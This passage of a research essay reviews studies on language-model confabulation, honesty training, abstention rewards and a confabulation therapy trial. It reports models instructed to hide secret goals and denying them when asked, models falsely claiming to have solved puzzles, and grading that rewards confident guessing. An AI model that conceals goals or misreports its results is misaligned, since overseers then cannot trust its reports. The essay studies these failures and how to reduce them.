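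A model's statement that it is unsure can be partly believed. Steering changes how often some models decline to answer, so their internal state has a causal link to what they say. But the internal signal often reflects whether the model recognizes a name, not whether it knows the fact in question, as with Claude's answer about Andrej Karpathy. Outside observers can also judge a model's uncertainty better than the model does if they compare several of its answers to the same question, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

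The reliability of a model's expressions of doubt also depends on what share of the questions it can answer. The models in the commit-abstain study declined about 73% of unanswerable questions and 29% of answerable ones. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, a refusal would raise the chance that a question was unanswerable from 10% to about 22%, so most refusals would still be unnecessary.

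**"I used the document."** The causal evidence is strongest for this kind of claim because, when Afendulev and colleagues transplanted a cache and left the text unchanged, the models' source reports changed to match the transplanted cache. An observer who had only the text could not have predicted that change. But it is still unclear whether the reports reflect which source the model used or only which sources it had.

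In ordinary use, an observer who sees the answer in the document would also guess that the model got it there. The model's report would be most useful when the document and the model's training data both contain the answer, but researchers have not yet shown that the report is accurate in that case. Until they do, users can best treat "I used the document" as evidence that the document supports the answer, which they can check by reading it.

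A model's claim that **"I reasoned this way"** has the weakest support. Claude's account of how it added numbers was false, and in the studies with hints and answer patterns, the written reasoning usually left out the influence the researchers had introduced. Reasoning written before the answer is more useful than an explanation written afterwards, because a reader can check each step and a researcher can change one to see whether the answer changes. Even if the answer changes, the written reasoning may still omit another influence.

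A user who suspects that a detail influenced a model's answer can test for it. Someone who wonders whether a job applicant's name affected a model's assessment could submit the same application several times with the name and several times without it, each time in a new conversation. Several trials are necessary because the model's answers also vary by chance. A consistent difference would show that the name mattered, even if the model gave other reasons for its assessment.

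## Can honesty training reduce fabrication?

Honesty training can mean training a model to output only what it represents as true, to detect whether it has the information needed to answer, or to identify where an answer came from. Training that improves one of these may leave the others unchanged.

Suppose a model gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July and adds that it read the date on his university web page. If its activations mark the date as a guess, the confident answer is insincere, and rewarding sincerity could change it to "I don't know". If its activations don't distinguish this date from one it has retained, the model is already reporting the best information it has, so there is no insincerity for training to remove. Confabulating patients can be sincere in the same way, as was the psychiatrist who left therapy to see her patients. A model could also give the right date, with good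 grounds for confidence, and still invent the web page.

Directly rewarding a model's reports about its sources is risky when nobody can check them. Afendulev and colleagues could arrange conversations in which they knew whether a model had needed the document, so a developer could reward accurate reports in such cases. For most facts learned in pretraining, nobody knows which texts the model learned them from, so the developer would have to reward reports that look right. If 80% of the medical claims in a test came mainly from journals, a model that always credited a journal would be right 80% of the time, even if it had no information about where it learned each claim. Training would strengthen the habit Nisbett and Wilson found in people, who gave the reasons an observer would have guessed.

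### Training a model to admit false answers

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit when it had said something false. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false one. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. They trained the model on its false answers as well as its admissions, so that it learned to admit mistakes it would actually make.

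They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it not to reveal that goal. When asked directly whether it had a secret goal, the original model always denied having one. The retrained model nearly always admitted it had one, and almost never confessed to a goal it did not have. This is a large effect from only 770 training conversations, none of which mentioned secret goals.

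A further experiment separated sincerity from accuracy. Li and colleagues chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 had answered wrongly in all ten attempts, usually with the same answer. When they trained it to call that answer false, which was correct, the wider honesty mostly disappeared. When they trained it to call that answer true, most of the wider honesty came back. The benefit therefore depended more on whether the reply it was trained to give matched what the model seemed to believe than on whether it matched the facts.

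This is promising for catching deliberate deception but not fabrication. A model trained this way would learn to stand by a false answer it gives consistently. The secret goals were also written in the model's instructions, so it only had to report text in its context. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't confess to a goal it can't put into words, and the same limit should apply to reporting a source it has no record of.

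The training also made the model worse at following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the confessions may therefore have happened because the model was less likely to obey the order to keep the goal secret, although Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

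A model that can distinguish a guess from a retained fact still needs an incentive to indicate which it is giving. Right-or-wrong grading provides none, because a blank scores no higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained fabrications.

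Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, the examiner sets L = t/(1 − t). With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The expected scores are then

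at 60% confidence: 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

at 80% confidence: 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2

The model should therefore say "I don't know" in the first case and answer in the second. If wrong answers carried no penalty, it would do better to answer in both cases.

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. Otherwise, a model that often abstains will score better under some penalties, and one that guesses more will score better under others. If the penalty is stated, a model can adjust how often it abstains, so a single model could be the best at every penalty level.

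A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested this idea. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions, first normally and then with a safeguard in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The following percentages, calculated from the published scores, are for questions that did not mention a penalty.

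| | Right, normally | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about one-third to two-thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for every model. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty.

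The experiment shows how a scoring rule can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It doesn't establish the more important part of the argument, that developers would train their models differently if benchmarks changed. Users also rarely state how sure they want a model to be, as the paper concedes.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. Answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may estimate their chances of being right more accurately, but the result shows that a model can respond to the incentive and still be too confident to abstain often enough.

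### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also build the penalty into training. A common reinforcement learning method scores several of the model's answers to the same question, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and the reward for "I don't know" varied. When that reward is 0.3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if 2p − 1 is greater than 0.3, where p is the probability of being right, so the model must be more than 65% sure. The table shows the results for two small models at this setting.

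| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, no "I don't know" option | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Qwen-3-4B, option added | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, after training | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, option added | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, after training | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The trained Qwen model gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers than the version that had to answer everything, but also more than a quarter fewer right ones. When it did answer, it was right 82% of the time instead of 67.5%, so it was not abstaining at random. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by several points.

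With the higher reward for "I don't know", Granite stopped answering altogether. Never answering earns the most reward for a model that is right less than half the time and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. But Granite could distinguish them to some extent, because when "I don't know" was worth zero, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got about 71% of those right. Training with the higher reward suppressed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

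*KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. Early in training, many groups of answers contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". If six of eight answers are wrong and score −1, and two are "I don't know" and score 0, the average is −0.75. Both abstentions score above the average, so training makes abstaining more likely, even on questions the model might soon have learned to answer. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap". It also found that when only right answers earned a reward, accuracy rose steadily but abstention soon fell to zero, as expected from the argument about grading.

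Recovering from the trap is hard because once all eight answers are "I don't know", they get the same score, and comparing them provides no training signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this loss of signal.

On open-ended maths problems, the Granite model almost never said "I don't know" before reinforcement learning, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and it never abstained afterwards either. To give it some abstentions to start from, Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right ones also fell, from 46% to 35%. Random replacement teaches a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. Replacing only the answers the model had got wrong should have taught it when to abstain,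 but this worked less well, perhaps because the model was already saying "I don't know" about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a penalty doesn't give a model information about how likely it is to be right. They compared two ways of improving a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. First, they trained the model itself with a penalty, but none of the four versions they tried gave consistent gains. Second, they left the model unchanged and trained a modified copy as a separate selector. The selector estimated how likely each proposed answer was to be correct, and the system showed the answer only if that estimate was high enough.

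On a set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9% of the questions with the selector, compared with 20.2% with a filter that used the original model's own confidence. With the selector, 14.5% of the answers given were wrong, compared with 23.0% with the filter. Of all the questions, about 4.5% got wrong answers with either method, while the share with right answers rose from about 16% with the filter to 26% with the selector. A change in caution alone would normally move both shares in the same direction, so the selector must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on a second set of questions, the system still scored worse than one that never answered. The selector also had more training questions than the penalised models, so the comparison doesn't show that penalties can't work.

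Other researchers have tried to make abstention more flexible or more useful. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty produces a single balance between answering and abstaining, and instead trains models to follow a confidence threshold stated in the question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a small model for declining to answer questions that lack necessary information and for correctly explaining what is missing. The model improved at both and still did well on answerable questions. Such explanations are safer to reward than a model's claims about where it learned something, because a grader can check the explanations against the question.

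### Admissions that vary from one training run to the next

A model that has learned to admit failure may lose the habit in later training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, so a computer can check every answer. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest reports of failure. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated this second stage 20 times.

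The 20 models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the test puzzles and admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. If two models each solved 40 puzzles out of 100, one at the low end of that admission range would leave about 45 failures unadmitted and one at the high end about six, but a benchmark of puzzle-solving would rate them as equal. In some of the unadmitted failures, the model did not mention the failure, but in 9% to 28% of all failures, depending on the run, it claimed to have succeeded.

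After training, ten models admitted more failures than the model they had started from and ten admitted fewer, so training did not consistently push them towards concealment. Because the reward ignored admissions, small accidental differences could determine how often a model admitted failures. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which slightly alters the rounding. Across six groupings, admission rates ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%.

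The same thing happened with a harmless phrase. The researchers trained models to say "Thanks for the question" in some replies, with nothing in the prompt to show when. After reinforcement learning, the models used it anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt showed whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after reinforcement learning. Admissions of failure therefore seem to be unstable because training didn't specify clearly when to make them, not because of anything specific to admitting mistakes.

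Telling the models that they had failed was not enough to make them admit it reliably either. They usually reported failure in a new paragraph, and inserting a paragraph break made them admit failures more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make them any more consistent.

To stabilise the admissions, Feng and colleagues penalised the model for drifting away from its starting version. In its usual form, the penalty at each token is

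β · Σ p(w) ln[p(w)/p₀(w)]

where p(w) is the probability the model now gives to a possible next token w, p₀(w) is the probability the starting version would give it, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The penalty is zero if the two versions agree. The researchers set β to 0.04 and applied the penalty only when the model had given a properly formatted but wrong answer, so that it remained free to change how it solved puzzles successfully.

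This reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate across 20 runs from 0.189 to 0.089. Part of the reduction came from slower learning, since unpenalised models that had made similar progress on the puzzles had a standard deviation of 0.139. The small models also solved somewhat fewer problems. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, the solve rate fell by about 8 percentage points. The models may have solved fewer problems because the penalty fell mostly on their failed reasoning, which they also had to change to improve.

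A model with 7 billion parameters did better. Across 19 pairs of runs, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and the solve rate rose by about 7 points. Feng and colleagues tested only one such model on one task, so they do not conclude that the remedy has no drawbacks for larger models. They also report that smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large variation.

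The penalty preserves whatever the starting model does, including any habit of bluffing. Rewarding admissions directly is the obvious alternative, but the experiments with computer code showed that this can't bring back a behaviour that no longer appears in the model's sampled answers, much as Granite couldn't learn to abstain on maths problems. A model can also find an arithmetic failure by checking its working, but it can't detect an invented birthday that way.

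### Treating patients who confabulate

Doctors have also tried to train people out of confabulating. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues treated 20 patients at a hospital in Granada who had been confabulating for at least three months (*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, 2017). All of them acted on their false beliefs, for example by trying to leave for work. Ten began treatment at once, and the other ten first spent three weeks on a waiting list.

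The treatment took nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a news story, an animal they were asked to imagine or a photograph of the therapist on a beach. They recalled the items immediately and again ten minutes later, and said whether they had seen, heard or imagined each one and whether it came from the therapist or from themselves. The therapist then corrected every error by showing the original material again, and told patients that not answering was better than guessing.

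The researchers tested everyone on different material, without feedback, before and after the three weeks. The table gives the average number of responses per patient.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
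| Wrong source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| Correct source | 26.1 | 38.0 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

Treated patients' correct answers almost doubled, while their number of non-answers did not change significantly. This looks more like better retrieval or better checking than a stricter standard for answering. The Qwen model trained by Jha and colleagues, by contrast, made fewer errors mainly by answering less, and it lost correct answers as a result.

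The share of wrong source judgements fell from 49% to 24%. This doesn't prove that source monitoring itself recovered, because the patients were now recalling more real items and fewer invented ones, and the sources of real items are probably easier to identify. Outside the tests, relatives and therapists reported that nine of the ten treated patients stopped acting on false beliefs altogether, while all ten on the waiting list continued to do so.

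The trial has serious weaknesses. The researchers did not assign patients at random. At first they alternated between the treatment group and the waiting list, and later they put patients from the city of Granada on the waiting list and those from elsewhere in the treatment group.

The therapist, who wrote down the answers, knew which group each patient was in. The researchers analysed the first six patients in each group before deciding to recruit more, and they registered the trial only after they had the results. Five of the ten patients on the waiting list left hospital before they could be treated. Nobody on the waiting list got the same amount of time with a therapist without the feedback, so attention and practice could explain part of the effect. The claim that the benefit lasted beyond 18 months is based on one patient.

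Still, the difference between the groups was very large, and the five patients on the waiting list who later had the treatment also improved. Triviño and colleagues argue that damaged brain processes could hardly have recovered in three weeks, so the patients must already have been able to check their memories but were not doing so. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly.

### Why feedback is not a gradient update

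The therapist's correction and a model's reward both follow an error, but they carry very different information. A patient who wrongly remembers a piano sees the guitar again and can compare the two. A model in reinforcement learning gets only a score. The software then changes the weights by an amount proportional to

A · ∇ ln p(answer)

where A is how far the answer's score was above or below the group's average, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in weight space that would make the whole answer more likely. Nothing in this formula identifies the false part of the answer, the right answer or the source of the mistake. If confident wording or a realistic reference tends to accompany high scores, the update strengthens that too.

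Patients can also learn to say what a therapist wants to hear, a risk Triviño and colleagues limited by using only material they could check. They left imagined events out of the sessions about patients' own lives because they could not compare those events with reality. They also observe that when relatives argue with patients without clear proof, patients often defend one confabulation with another. A developer who rewards convincing answers to "Where did you get that?" without knowing the true source could similarly train a model to defend one fabrication with another.

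Feedback written into a conversation is closer to the therapist's correction, because the model can read it alongside its earlier answer. In the word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues, such feedback changed which source the models favoured but did not make them better at telling the sources apart. Feedback also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a new conversation starts without it. A gradient update lasts, but it can alter behaviour unrelated to the error, as when GPT-4.1 became less likely to follow a developer's instructions.

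Training is most likely to work like the treatment when a model already has the relevant information and doesn't use it. Nguyen and colleagues found that components in the commit-abstain circuit contained more information about whether a question was answerable than the models' decisions reflected, so a reward might strengthen the connection between that information and the decision. But a model may have no information about where it learned a fact in pretraining. A developer could check by training a model on fictional documents, rewarding it for correctly reporting which document each fact came from, and then testing it on new documents whose subject and style give no clue to the answer. If the model did no better than someone guessing from the content, the reward would have taught it only to give plausible sources.
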